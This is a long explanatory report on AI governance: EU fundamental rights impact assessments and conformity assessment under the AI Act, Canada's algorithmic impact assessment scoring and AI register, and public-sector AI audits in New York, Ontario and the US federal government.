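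The duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment starts on 2 December 2027. The European Commission opened a draft template for comment from 16 November 2026 to 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The template is a questionnaire that follows the order of Article 27, and the AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. A draft explanatory notice covers who must do the assessment, when, and how the deployer's work relates to the provider's. The Commission also invited deployers to try the template on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, and the Commission plans to put it online.

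Many of these organisations already write data protection impact assessments. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires one when the use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. On paper, this assessment covers every right, but the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero does not think it makes a second one redundant. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports his finding that, in practice, these assessments give little attention to rights other than data protection and explain the final decision in data protection terms.

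The CV-ranking tool shows the difference. The hospital could have a lawful basis for processing every CV, store the CVs securely and delete them on time, yet the tool could still rank people with career breaks at the bottom. A data protection assessment should catch this, but someone working through headings such as storage limits and data transfers could easily miss it. Both assessments can be combined in one form, as in the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which is 64 pages long.

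### Rating each right separately

Article 27 does not specify how to judge the size of a risk. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers one method, written for researchers who apply for EU funding for projects that use AI. The note is advisory, although under its checklist ethics reviewers should ask for an assessment when a proposal lacks one. Mantelero presents the method as aligned with the AI Act, but according to Rijo, the note cites only the Act's original 2024 text.

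The assessor first identifies which rights the system could affect. For each right, the assessor judges likelihood by how probable the harm is and how many people it could reach, and severity by how bad the harm would be and how hard it would be to put right. The assessor then gives each right an overall rating of low, medium, high or very high, without converting the ratings into numbers or averaging them across rights.

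For the invented benefits system, the assessor might rate the risk to the right to social security as high, because people could lose money they need without learning that a program had closed their claim. The risk to data protection might be low and the risk of discrimination medium. The assessment keeps these three ratings separate, so the low rating for data protection does not offset the high one for social security, and the department still has to deal with the wrongly closed claims. It might have an officer check a sample of closed claims every week, then rate the risk to social security again to see how much remains.

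Catalonia's data protection authority, APDCAT, released free software in October 2026 that takes organisations through a similar process. It follows a model from a working group led by Mantelero (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). The group tried the model on four real cases and concluded that the model didn't need long checklists. APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters.

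### What a total can hide

Canada's current point values show how averaging can hide a serious harm. A system with the worst possible answer to all 20 impact questions would score 52 points. If it scored nothing in the other areas, its total would be 30.8%, which falls in Level II, where a system can make final decisions without a person. A real system would score some points in other areas, but it would need about 35 more, for matters such as its data sources, before a person had to make the final decision. The data area can contribute up to 55 points, slightly more than the impact area.

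Individual questions can also have odd weights. In the second unemployment insurance form, connecting to other IT systems added 4 points, while "little to no impact" on people's economic interests added 1. If the four answers to the economic question run from 1 to 4 points, a devastating effect on someone's income adds only 3 points more than a trivial one, less than the 4 points for connecting to another computer system.

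Officials can also easily influence the score without lying. Whether stakes are "very high" or clients "particularly vulnerable" is a matter of opinion, and the official answered no to both for people claiming unemployment insurance. The first form put the loss from a wrongly closed claim at $300 (median) or $900 (average), and rated this as little or no economic impact. The Secretariat also instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm, but not for risk questions, where a department that hasn't investigated a danger gets a lower score than one that has found it.

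But the advantage of a score is that it can trigger binding requirements. A department whose system scores Level III can't let the software make the final decision. Article 27 sets no rating at which a European hospital must stop, so a hospital could rate the risk of discrimination as "very high", send the form to the authority and start using the tool. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, would still apply.

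Scores also make it easier to compare systems assessed with the same version of the questionnaire. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) traces how the process changed over the years. In June 2025 the Canadian government added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. A score of 30 points from 2023 therefore can't be compared with 30 points from 2026.

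Rating each right separately leaves more to judgement than adding up points. One careful assessor could rate a risk medium and another high, and no calculation would show who was correct. Each rating also loses some detail, because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can get the same rating. But the judgement is visible. A reader who sees "social security: low" can ask why, whereas someone given "30 points" first has to find the answer that matters among dozens.

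A government with hundreds of systems probably needs a score to decide which ones to examine more closely. It could avoid the worst effect of averaging by letting the most serious answer set a minimum level, so that a "very high" impact on anyone's health or income puts the system in Level III or above, whatever the total score. Separate ratings are a better guide for deciding about a particular system, provided that the law or the organisation's own policy attaches consequences to a high rating.

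### Should organisations assess themselves?

Both designs rely on the organisation that wants to use the system. The main argument for this is that insiders know the most and can still change the plan easily. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst accepted that regulators need this knowledge, but expected companies to shape the assessment to serve their own goals, such as avoiding liability and making a profit. He distinguished two aims of an assessment. The first is to make developers consider social harm early, which he thought would be difficult to achieve in the short term. The second is to produce documents that policymakers can learn from, which can succeed even if companies comply only partly.

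The two unemployment insurance forms fit his argument fairly well, although he wrote mainly about companies and the forms come from a government department. The pasted paragraphs are poor evidence of early reflection. The forms are still useful as documents because an outsider can add up the points, compare the answers and find the contradictions. Two forms are too few to establish how common these faults are.

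Canada uses peer review to check departments' self-assessments. Under the peer review guide, reviewers first compare the department's answers with the evidence to confirm the impact level, and the department must resolve any discrepancies before the review continues. Reviewers should have at least five years' relevant experience or an equivalent mix of education and experience, and must disclose conflicts of interest, including payment for the review. The guide also warns against reciprocal reviews between departments. These rules are sensible, but the department chooses the reviewer, and only systems at Level II or above need one. If a department wrongly scores its system at Level I, no reviewer has to check the score. Random reviews of Level I assessments would fix this at modest cost.

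Honest assessors also have trouble knowing what counts as good enough. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told Canadian parliamentarians that departments had looked for a standard to meet, but "Unfortunately, that wasn't developed", according to the record on openparliament.ca. Without a standard, a department that runs one quick bias test and a department that runs twenty can both truthfully answer that they have a documented process.

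### Consulting the people affected, and publishing the result

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), argued that assessors construct "impacts" in order to measure them, and that these can come to differ from the harm people actually experience. They concluded that affected people should help define the impacts. For example, an official comparing the $900 loss with the whole insurance programme may see little or no impact, while a claimant behind on the rent would see it differently, and a more accurate calculation can't settle which of them is right.

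Canada's scoring gives departments little reason to consult. A department can earn 67 of the 77 mitigation points without any points for consultation, and it needs only 62 for the discount. For both unemployment insurance models, the department consulted only people inside government. The EU's AI Act is no stricter, since Article 27 does not require deployers to involve representatives of affected groups. A recital, which explains the law but is not binding, suggests only that they could do so where appropriate.

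Others doubt that consultation would achieve much on its own. Sloane, Moss and colleagues warned in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022) that organisations can use it to look legitimate, or take people's time and knowledge without giving them any power. Later evidence in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) supports this worry. Delgado and colleagues examined published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners, and found that participation mostly meant asking people for their views, seldom letting them share in decisions. These problems are a reason to change how organisations consult. For the benefits system, the department could invite claimants before it settles the ratings, pay them for their time, and publish a reply to each objection it rejects.

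Publishing an assessment lets people object even if nobody consulted them. But officials who expect hostile readers or a lawsuit may write as little as possible. A regulator could reduce this problem by receiving the full assessment in confidence and publishing a summary.

The EU has partly taken this route. The full FRIA results go to the market surveillance authority, and the Act as adopted in 2024 also requires public authorities to enter a summary of the findings in an EU database. The part of the database covering uses such as policing and migration is closed to the public. Private banks and insurers do not have to enter a summary. A Canadian claimant can therefore look up how the department answered each question, while a European who was refused a loan by a bank's system has no general right to read the bank's assessment.

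## Do public bodies follow the AI rules they set themselves?

A Canadian claimant can look up a department's answers only if the department has completed and published an assessment, and hardly any departments did so in the first few years. In February 2021, ten months after the duty took effect for new systems, *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* (Borthwick, 2021) cited a Globe and Mail report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board, the body that had written the rule.

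### Canada's published assessments

The number of published assessments had risen to five by the government's third review of the directive, on which it consulted outside groups in 2022. Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* reported 22 in August 2024, nearly half of them for immigration department systems. More have been published since, including an assessment of facial recognition for passports released in August 2025 and listed on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*.

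In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, the officials Bitar, Hall and Deshaies gave three reasons for the slow start. The directive covered only new systems, and many departments had moved resources to the pandemic response. They also thought many institutions might not have known about the directive or which kinds of system it covered. Penalties for ignoring the directive can range from compulsory training to fines for individual officials, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action.

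In one early case, the Department of National Defence used two AI hiring services to recruit executives without an algorithmic impact assessment or a privacy assessment. According to Borthwick, the department replied that AI had not made the final hiring decisions. This was a weak defence because the directive also covers software that only assists an official. The department could have argued more plausibly that the directive then applied only to services for people outside government, which arguably excluded its own recruitment.

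### How many systems should have an assessment?

The government published its first AI register in November 2025, listing 409 systems from 42 institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry and found that 39% of the systems, about 160, were in production and 44% were in development.

Comparing 22 assessments with 160 working systems is an unfair basis for concluding that departments skipped most assessments, because the two counts are 15 months apart and the directive covers only systems that make or support decisions affecting people's rights, privileges or interests. A chatbot that summarises documents for officials, for example, doesn't need an assessment. The directive also leaves out systems from before April 2020, as Macdonald (2025) told a procurement audience in *Responsible AI in the Canadian Federal public service*, and the government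 has used AI since at least 1994. *SCITUS* (2026) gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply, presumably with the directive as amended a year earlier.

The register can't be used to work out a fair figure either. Das and colleagues classed 86% of the systems as internal, which would leave about 57 that serve the public directly, but a tool that only officials use can still affect the public. One such model picks out unemployment insurance claims where a recalculation would change nothing, much like the two models whose assessments contradicted each other. Another tool, at the border agency, flags high-risk travellers using 28 banks of personal data. The register has no field showing whether a system has had an impact assessment. *Canada's proposed AI Register*, by the legal scholar Teresa Scassa, recommended adding links to the published assessments.

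According to the Government of Canada, officials compiled the register from existing sources, including published impact assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. Departments then validated the data. The register could therefore easily omit systems that no department had assessed and no journalist or member of parliament had asked about, which are the most important ones for a compliance check to find. More than 150 federal bodies have no entries. Some may use no AI, but readers can't tell which.

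The Canadian government describes this version of its AI register as an early one, meant to gather comments. In *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat promised a public consultation in 2026, followed by an improved version that institutions would update regularly.

### What the government's reviews changed

Canada's reviewers found several faults in the directive. It required a "meaningful explanation" of decisions without defining one. It required peer review without saying when the review should happen or requiring departments to publish anything about the result. It required departments to test data for bias but did not address bias that comes from the model. The reviewers also criticised their own timetable, which required the Secretariat to review the directive every six months, and proposed a two-year interval.

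The government amended the directive in April 2023, widening its scope and adding measures on explanation, bias testing, data governance and peer review. It also added questions about why departments wanted to automate a decision. A fourth review led to further amendments in June 2025, which the government says strengthen testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability.

These changes mostly improve what a department must do once it has decided that the directive applies. They do less about departments that never start an assessment. Kaye interviewed Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, who co-wrote the third review and oversaw the process at the Secretariat. Deshaies said that assessments had improved since 2019 and tended to be more robust when departments worked with the central team, which is optional. IT departments often completed early assessments alone, without lawyers or specialists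 in the service concerned. Both officials were describing a programme they ran, but their account is consistent with the faults in the unemployment insurance forms.

### A lawyer's use of the published forms

William Tao, an immigration and refugee lawyer in British Columbia, represents people whose applications pass through the immigration department's automated systems. The department's impact assessments are his main public source of information about those systems. Tao has criticised the assessment process, but he told Kaye that one release had surprised him.

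The department published an impact assessment of a tool that sorts work permit applications under Canada's international youth work programme, along with its analysis of how the tool affected different groups, such as women and older applicants. Tao and other lawyers had asked for such analyses before, with little success. They learned from this one that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect the category in which the tool places an applicant.

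A lawyer who knows this can ask whether a client's country of origin led to closer scrutiny, and can submit evidence on the point before an officer decides. Kaye does not report that any applicant won a case this way, so the example shows that publication gives affected people information they can use, but not that it changes outcomes. The useful details also came from an attachment that departments had rarely released, while the standard form revealed little about how the system worked.

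### What registers leave out

A register entry usually contains less than an assessment. Das and colleagues examined the Canadian entries using a framework for studying how software, office procedures and officials' judgement interact. They found that the entries describe technical capabilities and expected savings but rarely explain how staff learn to interpret the results or recognise errors. About 24% do not specify the data used. An entry for software that verifies identity documents states that it works "when certain criteria are met" but does not explain what happens to people with a blurred scan.

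The counts are reliable because they come directly from the register. The conclusions about what is missing depend more on interpretation, since one researcher did the first coding and the team settled disagreements by discussion. The study also examined only the register entries, so a department may train its staff well without mentioning it there.

The Dutch national register is more informative. It covers municipal and national bodies, is open to public searches, and lists the specific data each system uses. Scassa counted 13 entries related to policing, including facial recognition and predictive policing models. Governments often treat police systems as too sensitive to disclose, so these entries weaken the case for a blanket exemption. Scassa accepts that some systems, such as those that defend against cyberattacks, may have to stay off a public list. A government could still record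 them on a confidential list that its auditors can read.

### What outside auditors found in New York and Ontario

The officials responsible for the rule carried out Canada's federal reviews, whereas New York's State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audits agencies that other officials run. His 2023 audit of New York City covered the police, the Department of Education, the Department of Buildings and the children's services agency for the period January 2019 to November 2022.

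None of the four agencies had a formal policy for tracking what its AI tools were for or what they did, according to City & State (2023), and only children's services kept detailed records of its tools. The Department of Buildings said it did not use AI itself. But it allowed the private inspectors it approves for façade examinations to use AI, so software could influence a safety inspection without appearing on any list of the city's tools.

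DiNapoli made three recommendations, and on 27 August 2026 he reported that the city had only partly implemented each of them. By April 2026 the city had written definitions of AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun to develop a risk assessment process. According to Smart Cities Dive, it still lacked requirements for approving tools, procedures for checking data quality, and monitoring for accuracy and bias, among other things. In NIST framework terms, the city had done part of the Govern function and little of the Measure function.

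City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city's risk assessments were done on a "consultative or voluntary basis" and that it relied on agencies to report their own tools. The inventory of tools was incomplete, and the public had no formal way to raise concerns. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation replied that it was reviewing the recommendations and that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. Even if that is true, the inventory could still be incomplete, because the number of tools in use may have grown faster.

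The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025) measures the city's progress against 37 planned actions, such as supporting agencies and working with outside organisations. A city can complete many actions like these before any agency has to test a tool or stop using one.

A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability may strengthen the system. Laws that the City Council passed in 2025 required the city to create the office by June 2026 to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and handle complaints from the public. In the summer City Hall told City & State that the work was moving ahead and that the budget included six posts, but it had announced nothing further by the time of the follow-up audit. Six people could investigate complaints and examine the riskiest tools, but they could not also search every city agency for unreported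 ones.

DiNapoli found similar weaknesses in the state government. His April 2025 audit covered four agencies, responsible for services for older people, prisons, motor vehicles and transport (Bay News 9, *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI*, 2025). The agencies' uses of AI included monitoring prisoners' phone calls. The state had an AI policy, but it was brief and left agencies to work out their own responsibilities. According to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025), the policy contained no means of enforcement and no inventory of systems in use. The state had just hired its first chief AI officer when the audit came out (Government Technology, *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*).

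Neither audit used a random sample. DiNapoli chose four bodies each time, perhaps because their uses of AI looked risky, so the results don't give a failure rate for the whole city or state. But the lack of central rules and inventories affects every agency.

Ontario's AI directive has testing requirements. The province's Document Verification Service uses facial recognition to confirm the identity of people who register for online government services, and its vendor supplied test reports. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that the ministry had not dealt with gaps in those reports, and called for more testing for bias. A reviewer who checked only that the reports existed would have counted them as compliance and missed the problem.

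### The US federal rule for high-impact AI

US federal agencies have more detailed duties. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. Software that recommends whether to refuse someone a disability benefit would normally qualify.

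For such a system, an agency must

- test it before use and write an impact assessment
- monitor its performance and any harm it causes
- train the people who operate it and make sure a person can intervene
- give people affected by a decision a way to appeal
- collect feedback from users and the public

Agencies had until April 2026 to apply these practices to a system or stop using it. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must report waivers to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary of them.

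The memorandum is stricter than Article 27 of the EU's AI Act in one respect, because an agency must stop using a system that fails the requirements. But the agency decides whether a system is high-impact, and its own official grants the waivers. An agency that wrongly classifies a benefits tool as low-impact needs no waiver and has nothing to report, so a short list of waivers could mean good compliance or poor classification.

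Inventories could help outsiders tell the difference. Executive Order 13960 already required agencies to list their AI uses, and each department keeps its own list, but most of the lists the Government Accountability Office examined before the memorandum had gaps.

### How a missing entry affects every later check

Suppose a city uses 200 tools that need an impact assessment, but its agencies have listed only 140. An auditor checks all 140 and finds a proper assessment for 126, so the city reports 90% compliance. The true figure depends on the 60 unlisted tools. If none of them has an assessment, it is 126/200, or 63%. If all of them do, it is 186/200, or 93%. More generally, if *c* is the share of tools on the list and *r* is the compliance rate among them, then

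*c* × *r* ≤ true compliance rate ≤ *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*)

Checking the listed tools more carefully does not narrow this range. The true figure is probably near the bottom, because an office that didn't report a tool is unlikely to have assessed it. In practice the city is worse off than in the example, because it doesn't know that the total is 200.

Leaving a tool off the list also weakens the other checks. Nobody schedules a bias test for it. If the vendor discovers a fault, the city can't tell which agencies need to switch the tool off. People harmed by the tool may not know that software was involved, and so may see no reason to complain about it.

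A list of every AI tool would be unusable, however. Canada excludes AI built into low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers, which few people would need to see listed. It is difficult to base exclusions on a tool's effect on people and to apply them consistently. New York City's agencies still disagreed about what counts as AI when State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli followed up on his audit, so two agencies could use the same product and only one report it.

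An auditor can estimate how many tools are missing from the register by picking a few offices at random, going through their purchase records, asking staff what software they use, and checking whether each tool is listed. If 6 of 20 tools found this way have no entry, the register is probably missing a substantial share of what the agencies use, though a sample of 20 gives only a rough figure. This method also catches tools agencies would not think to report, such as a contractor's software used in a façade inspection.

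## How does conformity assessment work under the EU AI Act?

For seven of the eight areas of use on the EU AI Act's high-risk list (Annex III), including recruitment, the provider carries out the whole conformity assessment itself, without needing approval from an outside assessor. Canada's register and New York City's inventory also rely on self-reporting, but there public bodies report their own tools.

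Suppose the vendor of the hospital's CV-ranking tool launches it in January 2028, a month after the high-risk duties begin for recruitment software.

### Deciding whether the tool is high-risk

The vendor initially decides whether its product is a high-risk AI system. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* tells it to start by establishing whether the product is an AI system as the Act defines one, and what its intended purpose is. An AI system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs a third-party assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, as recruitment is.

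A provider can claim an exemption for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, gives the four situations in which this is possible. The system

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of something a person has already done
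- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review
- performs a preparatory task for an assessment

The vendor can't claim an exemption on the grounds that ranking CVs only prepares for the recruiter's decision, because no exemption covers a system that profiles people. In EU law, profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, which includes scoring applicants on their suitability for a job. A program that only puts CVs into a standard layout would have a much stronger case for an exemption.

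A provider that claims an exemption must write down its reasons before sale, register the system in an EU database and give the reasons to any authority that asks for them. It does not need anyone's agreement first. A wrongly exempted system skips all the later steps. The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft in July, when the public consultation closed.

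### What Articles 8 to 15 require

Article 8 requires high-risk systems to comply with Articles 9 to 15, taking into account their intended purpose and the state of the art.

| Article | Main requirement | Example for the CV-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, including from misuse, reduce them, and test against measures and thresholds set in advance | Decide before testing which impact ratio is too low |
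| 10: data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for bias and gaps | Compare the applicants in the training data with those who apply to hospitals |
| 11: technical documentation | Write it before sale and keep it up to date | Describe the scoring model, its data and its test results |
| 12: logs | Build in automatic recording of events | Record each score and the version that produced it |
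| 13: instructions | Tell deployers about accuracy, limitations and known risks | State that the tests did not cover people with career breaks |
| 14: human oversight | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system | Let recruiters reverse a ranking, and make them aware of the tendency to trust it too much |
| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each | Resist CVs containing hidden text meant to raise the score |

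Many of these requirements call for judgement. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", the data "sufficiently representative" and the accuracy "appropriate". The vendor has to set its thresholds in advance, but it can set low ones. The Act gives no number for the impact ratio, for example, so a ratio of 0.8 would pass if the vendor chose a threshold of 0.75 and fail if it chose 0.85.

Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The vendor of a hospital's recruitment tool can make the tool easy to overrule, but it cannot give the hospital's recruiters more time, so that problem belongs in the hospital's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

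Testing for some kinds of bias requires sensitive data. To find out whether the tool marks down people who have been ill, someone may need to know which applicants have been ill, and EU privacy law gives health data special protection. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if no alternative, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would work. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In July 2026 the European Union extended this permission to deployers, so the hospital could run the test itself, though it does not have to.

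### The quality management system and the technical file

While Articles 8 to 15 mostly concern the tool, Article 17 requires the vendor to have a documented quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring its products. The article lists 13 elements, including a strategy for complying with the law, data management, incident reporting, record-keeping and a statement of which managers and staff are responsible for what. Without such a system, a vendor with a fair tool might have no reliable way to notice that an update had made it unfair.

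The quality management system must be in proportion to the size of the company. Since July 2026, small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked companies have been able to meet some of its elements in a simplified way, which the Act previously allowed only for the smallest firms.

The technical documentation must be clear and complete enough for an authority or a notified body to judge whether the system complies. Small and medium-sized providers, and slightly larger companies that the EU calls small mid-caps, may use a simplified form, which the Commission must produce.

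The vendor must keep the documentation for ten years after the tool goes on sale, but it may have to keep the logs under its control for only six months. A nurse who complains 18 months after being rejected could therefore find that the record of her score is gone, even though a complete description of how the tool worked still exists. The hospital can avoid this by requiring the vendor, in the purchase contract, to keep the logs longer, within the limits of privacy law.

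### Which systems need an outside assessor?

Article 43 of the EU AI Act sets out two procedures for Annex III systems: internal control and assessment by a notified body. Products regulated under their own product law follow the procedure in that law.

| System | Procedure | Outside assessor? |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice | Internal control | No |
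| Annex III, point 1: biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications | Internal control or notified body | The provider chooses |
| Annex III, point 1: biometrics, in other cases | Notified body | Yes |
| Products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added | Depends on the product law |

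Harmonised standards are European technical standards that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, and common specifications are substitutes that the Commission can adopt itself.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* contains the internal control procedure, which is short. The vendor checks that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets Articles 8 to 15. It then checks that the way it designed and developed the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale, match the documentation. The vendor does not have to send the result to anyone for approval.

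The other procedure would apply if the hospital bought cameras that recognise the faces of patients with dementia who wander off, since remote biometric identification falls under point 1. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VII*, a notified body assesses both the camera company's quality management system and its technical documentation. It can obtain the training and test data if needed, demand further tests, and run its own if the company's tests are unsatisfactory. If every other means of checking has failed, it can ask for access to the model. Afterwards, it periodically audits the quality management system.

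The camera company must use a notified body in any of these cases:

- neither harmonised standards nor common specifications are available
- it has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it
- common specifications exist, but it has not applied them
- the EU published the standard with a restriction, in which case the notified body has to assess only the restricted part

If police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Providers of other biometric systems can choose any notified body.

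Software that helps doctors read X-rays would follow the assessment procedure in medical device law. Where that law requires a notified body, the same assessment must also cover Articles 8 to 15 and the quality management system. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. A product that also appears in Annex III follows its product law.

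### Declaration, CE marking and registration

Once the vendor concludes that its tool complies, it draws up an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for that conclusion. It puts the CE marking on the tool or, if that is impossible, on the packaging or accompanying documents. It also registers the tool in the EU database.

If a notified body took part in assessing the tool, its identification number follows the CE marking; otherwise, the provider assessed itself, and the hospital cannot treat the marking as outside approval. The hospital can ask to see the declaration of conformity, but the technical documentation contains more useful evidence. The provider has to show that documentation to authorities, but to customers only if a contract requires it.

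### Monitoring and reassessment after sale

The vendor must have a plan for collecting information on how the tool performs in use. The Commission was going to impose a single template for these plans, but the 2026 amendment replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for recruitment tools.

If the vendor has reason to think that the tool does not comply, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the employers that use it. Much of the evidence will come from those employers, because a vendor that never receives figures on who got interviews is unlikely to find out that its rankings harm people with career breaks.

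A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Under the Act, this is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Correcting a spelling mistake in the menu would not count, but replacing the scoring model probably would. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider described beforehand in the technical documentation do not count. This makes monthly retraining practical, but it also gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, covers substantial modification in its guide to conformity assessment.

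A deployer can become a provider without intending to. If the hospital's personnel department sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs, that new purpose makes the chatbot a high-risk system, and the hospital takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. Under the amended Article 25, the company that supplied the chatbot must then provide technical documentation, explain known limitations and give access for testing, unless it clearly stated that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. Suppliers have an obvious reason to include this prohibition in their terms of use, and personnel departments may miss it because few will read those terms.

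### What the 2026 amendment changed

The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The new dates also affect which systems are exempt. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market on the starting date unless its design later changes significantly. The amendment clarifies that, for every unit of the same type and model, the relevant date is when the provider sold the first one. If the vendor had launched its tool in November 2027 instead of January 2028, it could have kept selling identical copies to private employers without a conformity assessment. For systems intended for public authorities, such as the hospital's, providers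 and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The postponement therefore permanently exempts some products that vendors launch in the extra 16 months. It is hard to predict how many. Hiring software changes often, so many exemptions should be short, but vendors are the first to judge whether a change is significant. The rule also gives them a reason to delay improvements that would end the exemption.

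Providers that claim an exemption from high-risk status must still register their systems, but they no longer have to enter a short summary of their grounds or a list of the countries where the system is on sale. Readers of the database will see which of the four exemptions a provider relies on, but not why it thinks the exemption applies. Authorities can still demand the full reasoning, but journalists, researchers and rejected applicants cannot, even though they are the people most likely to notice a doubtful claim.

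Several changes deal with overlapping product law:

- Machinery, such as industrial robots, moves out of the AI Act's main regime. The Commission must write corresponding AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where other product laws already protect people at least as well, so that providers can skip the duplicate AI requirements.
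- Systems that meet the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.
- AI that serves only convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. Software that decides which lift answers a call would normally fall outside the definition, while software that stops the doors from closing on someone would fall inside it.

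The amendment also makes it easier to become a notified body. An organisation that already assesses products such as medical devices can submit a single application and go through one combined assessment where the product law provides for this. A body that tests face recognition may know nothing about chatbots, so new codes show which kinds of AI each body is competent to assess. There are 11 codes for product laws, 3 for biometric systems and 8 for underlying technologies.

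For systems that the AI Office supervises, the Commission is responsible for any compulsory third-party assessment and delegates the work to notified bodies. A body that does the work badly can lose the assignment immediately. The provider still pays the body directly.

### Were the standards, authorities and assessors ready?

The European Union cited delays in standards, authorities, guidance and the national arrangements for conformity assessment, and argued that starting on time would have raised costs without good reason. The evidence on standards supports this. According to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By late October 2026 the EU had published one harmonised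 standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management systems, and the rest were still in development.

That standard helps with Article 17 but not with Articles 8 to 15. Biometric providers therefore can't yet use internal control, because they need standards or common specifications to apply before they can choose it. Unless more of these are published in time, every biometric system launched from December 2027 will need a notified body. The CV vendor can assess itself even without standards, but it then has no presumption of conformity and must defend its own reading of words such as "appropriate".

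*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were also behind schedule a week before the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. These delays hold up assessors too, because a member state has to appoint a notifying authority before that authority can designate them. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some states were late in appointing the authorities that designate assessors of AI medical devices.

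It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the AI Act so far. The Commission lists designations in a public database, NANDO, where a biometric provider should look for a body with the right codes before planning a launch. The number of bodies alone would be a poor measure of capacity, since one might have two AI specialists and another fifty.

Notified bodies that already assess medical devices under product law may temporarily assess the AI in those devices too, if the authorities have checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin. If many bodies apply close to the deadline, the authorities will have little time to process the applications, and manufacturers could face a queue just as the assessments become compulsory.

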